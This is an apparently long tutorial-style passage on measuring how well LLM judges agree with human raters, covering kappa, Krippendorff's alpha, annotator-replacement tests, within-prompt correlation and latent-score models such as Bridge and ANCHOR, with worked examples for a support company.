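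Close pairs matter when the top systems are close, as Brocai and Becker acknowledge, and the support company's two systems probably are. They also matter when a judge picks the best of several responses from one model, as in the hard version of Sage, or when someone acts on each verdict separately. In those cases, the errors can't average out over a large ranking.

Errors on close pairs also don't average out when they favour one system. Suppose 700 of the company's 1,000 pairs are nearly equal, system B always writes the longer reply, and the model judge picks the longer reply in 60% of those 700. B wins 420 of them. If the other 300 pairs split evenly, B's overall win rate is 57%, even though its replies are no better. Repeating the comparisons or swapping the order of the replies may not reveal this bias, because the judge could give the same verdicts each time. To look for it, the company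 can ask its staff to mark which of the 100 shared pairs are close, then check whether the model judge favours B on those pairs more than the staff do.

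## Checking agreement between human and model judges

Suppose the company's staff and its model judge compare the same 100 pairs of replies and agree on 80. Whether that is good enough depends on how much of the agreement is due to chance and how often the staff agree with one another. Even when agreement is high, the disagreements may mostly favour one system.

### Agreement beyond chance

*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

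κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Chance agreement depends on how often each judge gives each verdict. If both judges pick the first output in half of the pairs, they would agree 50% of the time by chance (0.5² + 0.5²). With 80% raw agreement, kappa is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. If both judges pick the first output in 80% of the pairs, chance agreement rises to 68% (0.8² + 0.2²), and the same raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.12/0.32, or 0.375. A judge that always picked the first output would also agree with either of these judges 80% of the time, but with a kappa of 0.

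For comparisons, kappa also depends on how the evaluator codes the verdicts. Suppose the staff and the model judge each prefer system B in 80 of the 100 pairs, and the order of the replies is random. Their verdicts give a kappa of 0.375 when coded as "A" or "B". The same verdicts give about 0.60 when coded as "first" or "second", because each position wins half the time. The A/B coding gives no credit for knowing that B is usually better, so it is the stricter test of individual verdicts. Evaluators should report which coding they use.

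Another choice is whether to include ties. Suppose the staff prefer A in 40 pairs, prefer B in 40 and call 20 ties, while the model judge never calls a tie and picks each system 50 times. It agrees with the staff on 64 of the 80 pairs where they have a preference. If ties count as a third verdict, agreement is 64%, chance agreement is 40% and kappa is 0.40. Without the tied pairs, agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.60. Reporting both sets of results is useful because the gap shows how much of the disagreement comes from ties.

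### Agreement on scores

Plain kappa is a poor measure of agreement on scores because it treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as just as bad as one between 1 and 5. Suppose a staff member scores five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the model judge scores them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The two nearly agree, with the model one point more generous on the first four replies.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Identical scores | 20% |
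| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 |
| Weighted kappa (squared differences) | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (ordinal) | 0.81 |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | 0.83 |
| Intraclass correlation (consistency) | 0.95 |
| Ordinary correlation | 0.97 |

*Weighted kappa* penalises large differences more than small ones. The usual version squares the differences, averages them and divides by the average expected by chance:

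κ_w = 1 − (observed squared difference) / (squared difference expected by chance)

Here the observed average is 0.8. Pairing each of the staff member's scores with each of the model's scores gives an average of 4.0, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.8/4.0, or 0.80.

*Krippendorff's alpha* has the same form but works for any number of judges, even if some of them skipped some outputs. Its ordinal version measures the distance between two grades by how many of the given scores fall between them, so it doesn't assume that the steps of the scale are equal.

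The *intraclass correlation* estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from differences between the outputs. The model's tendency to score higher than people lowers the absolute-agreement version but not the consistency version. If the company only wants to rank systems that every judge has scored, the consistency version is enough. If it wants to send every reply scored below 3 back to the staff, it needs the absolute-agreement version.

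All of these figures rise if an evaluator first drops the outputs that judges disagreed on, as Steigerwald and Albrecht did.

### Single pairs and rankings

*Kendall's tau* measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of systems ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine systems form 36 pairs. In Han and Kim's study, the tau of 0.89 for the best judges means that 34 pairs were in the users' order and two were reversed. GPT-6 Luna's tau of 0.17 means that 21 were in the users' order and 15 were reversed. With two systems, tau can only be 1 or −1, so the support company should compare win rates instead.

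An older experiment shows that a judge can rank systems almost exactly as people do even when it disagrees with them on many single answers. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) had eleven language models and two word-matching programs mark nine systems' answers to 400 trivia questions. It measured agreement using *Scott's pi*, a relative of kappa that calculates chance agreement from the two judges' combined verdicts. One program marked an answer correct if it contained a reference answer. Its pi was 0.64, far below the 0.96 that people reached, yet its ranking of the systems had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. Its errors were consistent enough across systems to leave the order almost unchanged.

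In the same study, judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers could still give a system an overall score that was off by more than 10 percentage points, so raw agreement alone is not a reliable check. When pi was above 0.80, the error was at most about 5 points.

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* allows a similar comparison for pairwise judgements. The dataset has 1,271 short arguments from 20 debates and 13,952 pairs, each judged by one crowdworker for logic, rhetoric and contribution to the discussion. Twelve open-weight models judged the same pairs, and the researchers fitted Bradley–Terry models to the human and the model verdicts. The table shows averages over the three qualities.

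| Judge | Agreement on pairs | Kendall's tau between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, with examples | 52.9% | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with examples | 49.6% | 0.24 |
| Command-R 7B, no examples | 46.3% | 0.25 |
| Olmo 2 7B, with examples | 44.5% | −0.07 |
| Mistral 7B, prompted to reason | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| Baseline that always picks A | 46.9% | 0.08 |

Mistral 7B agreed with people half as often as Olmo 2 7B but produced a better ranking. Mistral called ties on 74% to 92% of pairs, which nearly always counts as a disagreement, but the few choices it made were somewhat informative. Olmo picked the second argument in 86% to 94% of pairs, so its verdicts depended little on the arguments.

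The paper's printed kappas do not show this problem. The baseline that always picks A has a printed kappa of 0.41 to 0.44, but any judge that always gives the same verdict must have a Cohen's kappa of 0. Llama 3.3 70B's printed kappa is 0.49, but recalculating it from the model's agreement rate and the share of each verdict gives about 0.19. An evaluator can catch such errors by running a constant judge through the same code and checking that its kappa is 0.

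Llama's kappa of 0.19 is close to the median of 0.22 in Han and Kim's study, where some of the judges' rankings were nearly the same as the users'. The ranking here is probably weaker because there is less data for each item ranked. Han and Kim had about 890 battles per system, whereas each argument appears in about 22 pairs. With so few comparisons, errors don't average out, and the human ranking is noisy too. A low kappa is therefore less of a problem for ranking a few systems on many prompts than for ranking many single outputs.

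### People as the standard

What counts as a good enough kappa depends on the task, because people agree more on some tasks than on others. The natural standard is how well one person agrees with other people. That can't be measured on the argument dataset, because only one crowdworker judged each pair.

A model's correlation with a panel's average score should be compared with one person's correlation with that average, not with the correlation between two people. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) uses recordings of English learners that about 80 trained people had scored for fluency. Two people's scores correlated at only 0.39 on average, but one person's scores correlated with the panel's average at 0.62, because averaging removes much of the noise. A model that correlates with the panel's average at 0.55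 therefore agrees with it less than one person does, even though 0.55 is higher than 0.39.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human judge. It needs at least three people who have judged many of the same items, usually 50 to 100. The test has five steps:

1. Leave out one person.
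2. For each item, measure how well that person and the model each match the remaining people. For verdicts, this is the share of the remaining people who gave the same one. For scores, it is based on the squared differences.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does. Items on which they do equally well count towards both.
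4. Subtract a cost allowance from the person's share, because the model is cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The model beats this person if its share is significantly higher than what remains.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The *winning rate* is the share of people the model beats, and it passes if this is at least 0.5.

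Suppose three staff members judge the same 100 pairs, and the evaluator leaves out the first. The model matches the other two better than the first does on 12 pairs, worse on 18 and equally well on 70. The model therefore does at least as well as the staff member on 82% of pairs, and the staff member does at least as well as the model on 88%. With an allowance of 0.2, the model's share has to exceed 68%. It does so by 14 points, or about 2.6 standard errors, so the model wins. With an allowance of 0.1, the threshold is 78%, and the model doesn't win because its lead is only 4 points, or about 0.7 standard errors.

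The model won the first test even though it matched the other staff slightly less well than their colleague did. Passing therefore means that the model is good enough for its price, and how good that is depends largely on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues found that the four models they examined passed on almost every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and failed on all but one dataset when it was below 0.05. An evaluator should choose the allowance before seeing the results and give a reason for it.

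The test covered ten datasets and six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. With a plain prompt, 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset passed. The table shows six of the datasets.

| Task | People | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews | Crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
| Answering questions about how climate articles frame their subject | Trained workers | 5 of 6 |
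| Rating the quality of prompts | Trained workers | 2 of 6 |
| Assessing models' emotional support for queer youth | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| Comparing chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| Scoring summaries (SummEval) | Experts | 0 of 6 |

Models did best on tasks that asked for information stated in the text, and worse on tasks that asked them to judge the quality of generated text. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority choice on 68% of the MT-Bench pairs but did not beat any of the experts. When asked to name the relationship between two words, it matched the crowdworkers' majority choice only 38% of the time but still passed the test. The crowdworkers were easier to beat because they agreed with one another only 33% of the time.

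MT-Bench was the only dataset of pairwise comparisons, and its result is less conclusive than it looks. On average, only about two of its three experts judged each pair, so leaving one out meant comparing the model with roughly one other person.

The failures on summaries are partly due to how the models used the scale. For one of the four criteria, whether a summary is consistent with its article, the experts gave a 5 in 89% of cases, while most models did so in only about 30%. Adding four scored examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate on this dataset from 0 to 0.77 in tests with three people and 100 items.

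This kind of imbalance can also make a weak judge look better than it is. Mistral 7B gave 5s about as often as the experts did and passed the test on this criterion, but its scores for summaries had a correlation of only 0.12 with theirs over all four criteria. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight in such cases. It also makes sense to test each criterion separately and to test a judge that always gives the most common score.

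### A test without shared annotators

The alternative annotator test works only if the same people have judged many of the same items. Crowdworkers often judge a handful of items and leave, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces single labels instead of whole annotators. Each item still needs at least three human labels, but they can come from anyone.

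The test draws a random set of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one label per item with the model's, and calculates alpha again. It does this several hundred times. The model passes if, in at least about 95% of the draws, the second alpha falls short of the first by less than a set margin. By default, the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement:

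margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If people reach an alpha of 0.40, the margin is 0.06, so the mixed labels need an alpha above 0.34. If people reach 0.90, the margin is only 0.01.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked the model to reason first, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. In 49 of those 71, replacing a human label with the model's raised agreement. When they counted the best of up to five prompts for each combination, 95 passed, but trying more prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. By this count, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 of 17, and GPT-5.6 Terra and the open-weight Gemma 3 12B on 8 of 17 each.

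One dataset allowed an independent check of the test because the correct labels of its images were known. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of these passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works for images with a correct label, but preferences between generated outputs have no correct labels to check against.

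The test's margin grows as people disagree more, and in simulations a model that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1. The researchers therefore advise using the test only if human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that, including two on generated images and visual designs, both at 0.12. When people agree so little, the evaluator should first find out why, perhaps by giving them clearer criteria.

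Where the test does apply, about 100 items are often enough. The support company would need three votes on each of its 100 shared pairs, or 300 votes, but any staff member could cast them. Neither test can detect a bias that people and the model share, such as a preference for long replies.

### Agreement within a prompt

A single coefficient for a whole dataset can also mix up two kinds of agreement. Suppose the staff and the model judge both score, from 0 to 10, two replies to an easy question and two to a hard one.

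| Reply | Staff | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, system A | 9 | 8 |
| Easy question, system B | 8 | 9 |
| Hard question, system A | 3 | 2 |
| Hard question, system B | 2 | 3 |

The correlation over all four replies is 0.95, because both judges gave lower scores to the replies to the hard question. But on both questions, the staff scored A higher and the model scored B higher. The *within-prompt correlation* is −1. An evaluator calculates it by subtracting each judge's average score for a question from that judge's scores for the replies to it, then correlating the differences.

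*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* found a milder form of this problem in real data. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Most of the variation (74% in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores) was between prompts, so the overall correlation mainly reflected agreement about which prompts got good responses.

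The study then used GPT-5's scores to pick the best of the four responses. The useful measure here is *recovery*, the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best responses − quality of random picks)

Recovery was 21%. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, against 25% for a random choice. These figures measure agreement with the dataset's reference scores and not directly with people, because the study did not collect new human votes to check those scores.

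Five other judges scored responses to about 500 of the prompts. All of them had a lower correlation within prompts than overall.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

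Easy cases can inflate even the better measures. When the study added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, even though the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart. The company should therefore test its model judge on replies from the two systems it wants to compare, not on a set that includes obvious failures.

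Part of GPT-5's weakness came from the scoring format. In one test, it judged the same 7,000 pairs both by scoring and by direct comparison.

| | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct verdicts, excluding ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct verdicts, counting ties as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score although the reference preferred one. When it compared the two responses directly, it picked a winner in nearly all of these ties and was right 78.5% of the time, so direct comparison often detected differences that the scores missed.

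The recovery figures are somewhat too high because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad response. In a stricter test with four responses per prompt, where the judge compared every pair and the study counted the tokens used, comparisons did worse than scores for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5. The support company has only two replies per question, so the matched test is closer to its situation.

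When all systems answer the same prompts, overall correlation seems a less reasonable measure for ranking whole systems than the study suggests, because the difficulty of a prompt affects every system and cancels out when they are compared. In the small example above, the overall correlation is 0.95, but the model judge ranks the two systems in the wrong order.

### Agreement on the difference between systems

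A model judge can agree well with human judges within prompts and still give the wrong result if its errors favour one system. Crayton (2026) argues in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* that evaluators should check the difference between systems that they plan to report, as well as the judge's overall accuracy.

Suppose systems A and B each invent a refund policy in 10 of 100 replies. The model judge catches all 20 cases, but it also wrongly flags 2 of A's good replies and 9 of B's. It is right about 94.5% of the replies, yet it reports a rate of 12% for A and 19% for B. For each system, the bias is the share of replies wrongly flagged minus the share wrongly passed, and the error in the comparison is the difference between the two biases:

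measured difference − true difference = bias for B − bias for A

Here that is 9% − 2%, or 7 percentage points. Equal error rates don't solve the problem either. If the judge misses a fifth of the invented policies and never flags a good reply, true rates of 10% and 30% become 8% and 24%, and the difference shrinks from 20 points to 16.

Crayton tested this on six models' answers to questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. Follow-up messages put different kinds of pressure on the models, and an automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer's F1 was 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the follow-up message.

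That range comes from small samples (1 of 38 answers at one end and 7 of 21 at the other), and a test for differences between the rates was not significant. A second check is more convincing because it used the same 300 combinations of model and question for each message. The automatic scorer measured a 9.3 percentage point increase in the rate of unsupported claims when a message expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, compared with a neutral message. The reference labels showed an increase of only 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero, so the scorer had overstated the effect by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons went in the same direction under both sets of labels.

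The reference labels came from a language model, Mistral Large 3, so the experiment doesn't measure how far the scorer was from human judgement. The arithmetic holds for any reference labels, though, and the check is easy to repeat with human ones.

The support company can run it on its 100 shared pairs. Suppose the staff and the model judge disagree on 20 pairs, with no ties, and the model prefers B in 14 of them and A in 6. The model's win rate for B is then 8 points higher than the staff's. The standard error is about 4.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 17 points. Because this range includes both zero and a large bias, the company can't be sure whether the model judge favours B. If the model prefers B in 55% of all 1,000 pairs, correcting for a bias of 8 points would reverse the result.

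## Placing both kinds of judge on one quality scale

The company can't tell from an average bias of 8 points which verdicts to distrust. If the model judge favours B because B writes longer replies, the correction should be large where B's reply is much longer and zero where the two replies have the same length. This correction requires modelling how the judge's verdicts differ from the staff's.

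Such models usually assume a *latent quality score*, an unobserved number that underlies the judgements of both people and model judges. Researchers in psychological and educational testing have long used this idea. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies it through a many-facet Rasch model, which puts the comments being rated, the survey questions and the raters on one scale.

Human and LLM judges differ in more than how noisy their ratings are. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted one Rasch model to human ratings of 1,600 summaries and another to LLM ratings of the same summaries, and the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. A useful statistical model therefore has to describe both what the two kinds of judge share and how they differ. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called Bridge, which works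 for both scores and pairwise comparisons.

### Cutoffs for grades and ties

Bridge gives each output a human score, Z^h, which can be any number. A series of cutoffs, α₁ < α₂ < … < α_K, divides the line of possible scores into grades from 0 to K. An output far above the last cutoff nearly always gets the top grade, and an output close to a cutoff could get the grade on either side. The chance of a grade of k or lower is:

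P(grade ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α_{k+1} − Z^h)))

Statisticians call this an ordered logit. The cutoffs don't have to be evenly spaced, whereas averaging scores assumes equal steps between them. The LLM judge has its own cutoffs, which can be lower if it is lenient. Cutoffs can be hard to estimate when a judge uses only part of the scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that a judge that gives only 3, 4 or 5 provides no data on where it would put the lower cutoffs.

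A comparison with ties is a scale with three steps: 0 for "A wins", 1 for a tie and 2 for "B wins". Z^h then measures how much people prefer B's output to A's. With cutoffs at −0.5 and 0.5, the formula gives these chances:

| Z^h | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 62% | 20% | 18% |
| 0 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| 1 | 18% | 20% | 62% |

A judge that calls more ties has cutoffs further apart. With cutoffs at −1.5 and 1.5, an evenly matched pair would tie 64% of the time instead of 24%. Because each kind of judge has its own cutoffs, the statistical model treats a tie from the staff as different evidence from a tie from the model judge. A judge that never ties has only one cutoff. If that cutoff is 0, the formula is the same as the Bradley–Terry model's, except that Z^h describes a pair of outputs rather than a pair of systems.

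### How the model judge's score differs

The model judge has a latent score of its own, Z^l, which Bridge ties to the human score:

Z^l = βZ^h + γᵀX

X is a list of measured features, such as length or the amount of bold text. In a comparison, each entry is B's value minus A's. γ holds one weight per feature, and γᵀX is the weighted sum of the features.

β measures how strongly the judge responds to the quality that people see. If β is 2, a difference that moves people by one unit moves the judge by two, so its verdicts are more one-sided. If β is close to 0, the judge hardly responds to what people value.

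γ measures what each feature adds to the judge's score when people see no difference. A weight of 0 for length doesn't mean that the judge ignores length, only that it values length as much as people do. Maia Polo and colleagues emphasise this because many corrections try to remove a judge's preference for length altogether. If people share some of that preference, removing it moves the judge further from them.

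### Fitting the model

Nobody can observe either latent score, but the evaluator can fit the model with the judge's probabilities and a sample of human labels:

1. Get the judge's probability for each verdict, using repeated runs if it reasons first. Maia Polo and colleagues used 50 runs. They also added 0.01 to each probability, so that none was zero, and rescaled the results to add up to 1.
2. Find the cutoffs and the value of Z^l for each item that come closest to reproducing those probabilities. The first cutoff is 0 by convention. In a comparison without ties, Z^l is simply the log-odds that the judge prefers B.
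3. Rearrange the equation to Z^h = (Z^l − γᵀX) / β. Then choose β, γ and the human cutoffs so that the human labels are as probable as possible.
4. Use the same equation to predict human judgements for the outputs that nobody has labelled.

Suppose the company fits this model to its 100 shared pairs, with no ties, and gets β = 1.5 and γ = 0.9 per 100 extra words in B's reply. If the staff find two replies equally good but B's is 100 words longer, Z^l is 0.9, and the judge prefers B 71% of the time. The fitted γ corrects for this length bias. The table shows three pairs for which the judge gives B an 80% chance of being better, so Z^l is 1.39.

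| B's extra length | Z^l without the length effect | Z^h | Predicted chance that staff prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 words | 1.39 | 0.92 | 72% |
| 100 words | 0.49 | 0.32 | 58% |
| 200 words | −0.41 | −0.28 | 43% |

Even when the two outputs are equally long, the prediction falls from 80% to 72% because the judge is more decisive than the staff. At 200 extra words, the correction reverses the verdict. Averaging the predictions over all 1,000 pairs estimates how often the staff would prefer B.

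### Six judges on two datasets

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and two models trained specifically as judges, Selene-1-Mini and Prometheus-v2. They used 2,780 responses from BigGen Bench, which people had scored on five levels, and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, including ties.

The researchers fitted the model with 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 human labels and tested it on other items. They used no features at this stage, so γ was 0. The corrected probabilities were consistently more accurate than the raw ones and better calibrated. For example, verdicts given a 70% chance matched the human verdict closer to 70% of the time. Bridge also matched or beat an ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities, and was clearly better on BigGen Bench. The main results are averages over all six judges, so they don't show whether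 a strong judge such as GPT-4.1 gained as much as the small ones.

Without features, the correction can't change which of two outputs has the higher latent score, because it divides every Z^l by the same β. Its gains must have come from better cutoffs and more realistic confidence. That helps with a judge that is too lenient or calls too many ties, but not with one that overrates long replies. Adding features brought the predicted probabilities closer to the human labels on both datasets but clearly raised accuracy only on Chatbot Arena, and the largest improvements came without features.

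Putting the labelled examples into the judge's prompt was a poor alternative. GPT-4o-mini improved only slightly with up to 80 examples, although annotated examples helped GPT-5.2 much more in Popov and colleagues' translation study.

To find out how people differed from the LLM judges, the researchers measured 47 features, merged the closely correlated ones, and tested the resulting set with a correction for multiple tests. On Chatbot Arena, three features had statistically significant weights for all six judges. A negative weight means people value the feature more than the judge does.

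| Judge | Length | Creativity and engagement | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 |

These judges gave longer responses less credit than people did, the opposite of the example above. The same was true on BigGen Bench, where the weights for length ranged from −0.39 to −0.83. A company that assumes its judge overrates length and penalises long replies to compensate could therefore make its results worse.

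However, noise could explain part of this pattern, because Bridge has no term for random error in the judge's latent score. Suppose people and the judge favor longer responses equally, but the judge's scores contain random error. Among pairs with the same judge score, people will then tend to prefer the longer response more often than that score suggests, because length carries information that the noisy score has lost. The fitted weight for length is therefore negative even though the judge has no bias against length.

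For every judge, the weight for length is about 1.5 to 1.7 times the weight for creativity. This fits the explanation above, since we would expect a similar ratio across judges if both weights largely reflected what people like. Maia Polo and colleagues instead attribute the similarity between judges to similar training. The size of a weight also can't be compared directly across judges, because a judge with more extreme probabilities has both a larger β and larger weights.

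The researchers also checked whether Bridge could find a bias they planted. In one test, they used GPT-4o-mini's scores in place of human ones and subtracted a feature, such as the number of headers, from the judge's latent scores. The estimated weight fell by exactly 1, as it should, but the algebra guarantees this for any data, so the test checks the code more than the method. In a more realistic test, they prompted GPT-4o-mini to give lower scores to responses with a given feature. The estimates mostly moved in the right direction, but less cleanly. When the prompt targeted headers, the weight for headers was −1.01 with a standard error of 0.71, and the weight for lists was −3.06.

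Finding the relevant features takes far more labels than recalibrating a judge. With a tenth of the Chatbot Arena data, or roughly 500 pairs, the method found only 8% of the differences it found with all the data, and with half the data it found 46%. The support company has 100 labelled pairs, so it should choose one or two features in advance, such as length, rather than search through dozens.

### A system that nobody has judged

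Suppose the company later builds system C and wants to know where it stands before the staff have read any of its replies. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, present a method for this called ANCHOR. It gives each system a human strength θ, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and describes the verdicts of model judge m as:

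P(m prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c_m(θ_i − θ_j) + h_m)))

The slope c_m corresponds to β in Bridge. The bias function h_m replaces γᵀX and can be nonlinear, so that, for example, the tenth extra sentence can count for less than the first. It depends on the features of the two outputs, and swapping the outputs reverses its sign.

The evaluator first estimates the old systems' strengths from past human comparisons. Holding those strengths fixed, it fits each judge's slope and bias function to that judge's past verdicts on the same systems. The judges then compare the new system with the old ones, and the evaluator chooses the value for the new system's strength that best explains their verdicts. Finally, it adjusts this estimate for errors from the earlier steps and calculates a confidence interval.

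For example, the staff's past comparisons put A at 0 and B at 0.4. After the bias function corrects for length, the model judge's verdicts put B 0.8 above A, so the judge's slope is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. The judge picks C over B in 70% of comparisons, which is 0.847 in log-odds. The bias function attributes 0.3 of this to C's longer replies. Dividing the remaining 0.547 by the slope puts C 0.27 above B, so the staff should prefer C to B about 57% of the time.

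This works only if the judge treats C as it treated the older systems. The past data must also include replies with features like C's. If no earlier reply had more than 300 words and C's have 600, the bias function's value at 600 words is a guess. Finally, the features must not rise and fall exactly with quality. If each better system also wrote correspondingly longer replies, we could not tell from the data how much the judge was responding to quality and how much to length.

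Zhou and colleagues tested ANCHOR on 211,209 Chatbot Arena comparisons among 20 systems. People made 23,284 of the comparisons, and ten model judges made the rest. The researchers treated each system in turn as new, hid its human comparisons, and estimated its strength from the verdicts of seven of the model judges. They computed 12 features for each response from its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.

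ANCHOR's estimates of system strength had a root-mean-square error of 0.182, compared with 0.287 for the best rival, which pooled human and model comparisons as if they all came from one judge. For two evenly matched systems, errors of these sizes would move the predicted win rate by about 4.5 and 7 percentage points. When the researchers inserted each system into the human ranking of the other 19, ANCHOR's placement was off by 0.55 places on average. The best rival on this measure was off by 0.85 places. It was a version of prediction-powered ranking, which corrects the results without modelling the judge's biases.

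The confidence intervals are less convincing. ANCHOR's were about half as wide as the pooled method's (0.367 against 0.738), but they contained the human reference strength for only 14 of the 20 systems, compared with 15 for the pooled method. 95% intervals should contain it for about 19. Some of the shortfall arises because the reference strengths are themselves estimates, and the intervals don't allow for the error in them. An evaluator should still treat ANCHOR's intervals as too narrow until a test on fresh human comparisons shows otherwise.

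### More model judgements don't fix the human scale

ANCHOR measures distance on a scale that only human comparisons can set. In the example, the human gap of 0.4 between A and B corresponds to a 60% win rate for B. If that rate came from 100 comparisons, its standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 55%, which is a gap of 0.2. The LLM judge's gap of 0.8 would then imply a slope of 4 instead of 2, and C would be only 0.14 above B. The LLM judge's verdicts fit both slopes equally well, so collecting more of them would not show which slope is right.

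Zhou and colleagues prove in general that multiplying all human strengths by some factor and dividing all slopes by the same factor leaves the probability of every model verdict unchanged. In their simulation with 1,000 human comparisons, raising the number of model comparisons from 1,000 to 16,000 considerably reduced the uncertainty due to the model judges but hardly changed the uncertainty due to the human data.

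The limit matters more for the distances between systems than for their order. Rescaling can halve C's lead over B but can't reverse it. When two systems are about equally strong, more model comparisons still keep improving the estimate of the difference between them. A company that only wants to know whether C is better than B can therefore get more out of cheap model judgements than one that wants to know by how much, provided the bias function is right.

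### When the features miss the real cause

Both methods can remove a bias only if it depends on something the evaluator has measured. Suppose the model judge overrates a confident tone, but the company records only length. B's replies are both longer and more confident, so the fit attributes the effect of tone to length. The correction works well as long as longer replies are also more confident. If the company then shortens B's replies without changing their tone, the correction disappears even though the judge still overrates that tone.

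If the missing feature is unrelated to any recorded one, all of the bias is added to the system's estimated strength. With a slope of 2, an unrecorded preference worth 0.6 in log-odds raises C's estimate by 0.3. The staff might like B and C equally, yet the model would predict that they prefer C 57% of the time. More verdicts from the same judge would only narrow the confidence interval around the biased estimate.

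A high rank correlation is not enough to show that the features are complete. In simulations where Zhou and colleagues left out a judge's preference for length, the estimated strengths put the new systems largely in the right order relative to each other, but in the wrong places relative to the old systems.

Maia Polo and colleagues examined a milder failure, in which the evaluator records the right features but assumes a linear effect when the true effect is curved. The predicted probabilities of human verdicts were off by an average of 2.5 percentage points with moderate curvature and 7.7 points with strong curvature. The estimated γ stayed accurate in both cases. These results are reassuring about errors in the equation's shape, but they don't show what happens when a feature is missing.

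The most direct safeguard is to have people judge some of the new system's outputs. The staff could compare 100 of C's replies with B's, and the company could check whether they prefer C about as often as the model predicts. If they prefer it much less often, the features are probably missing something about C.

### Estimating reliability without human labels

Some researchers estimate the strengths and a slope for each model judge from the model judges' comparisons alone, without any human data. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, and Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, both use what amounts to the ANCHOR formula without the bias function. A judge gets a steep slope, and so counts for more, if its verdicts fit a single ranking that also fits the other judges' verdicts.

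The slopes can differ greatly between judges. In a pool of eight, Xu and colleagues estimated 3.51 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo and 0.046 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. At a strength gap of 1, the Kimi model would pick the stronger system 97% of the time and the DeepSeek model 51%, barely better than chance, so it makes sense to discount the DeepSeek model's judgments.

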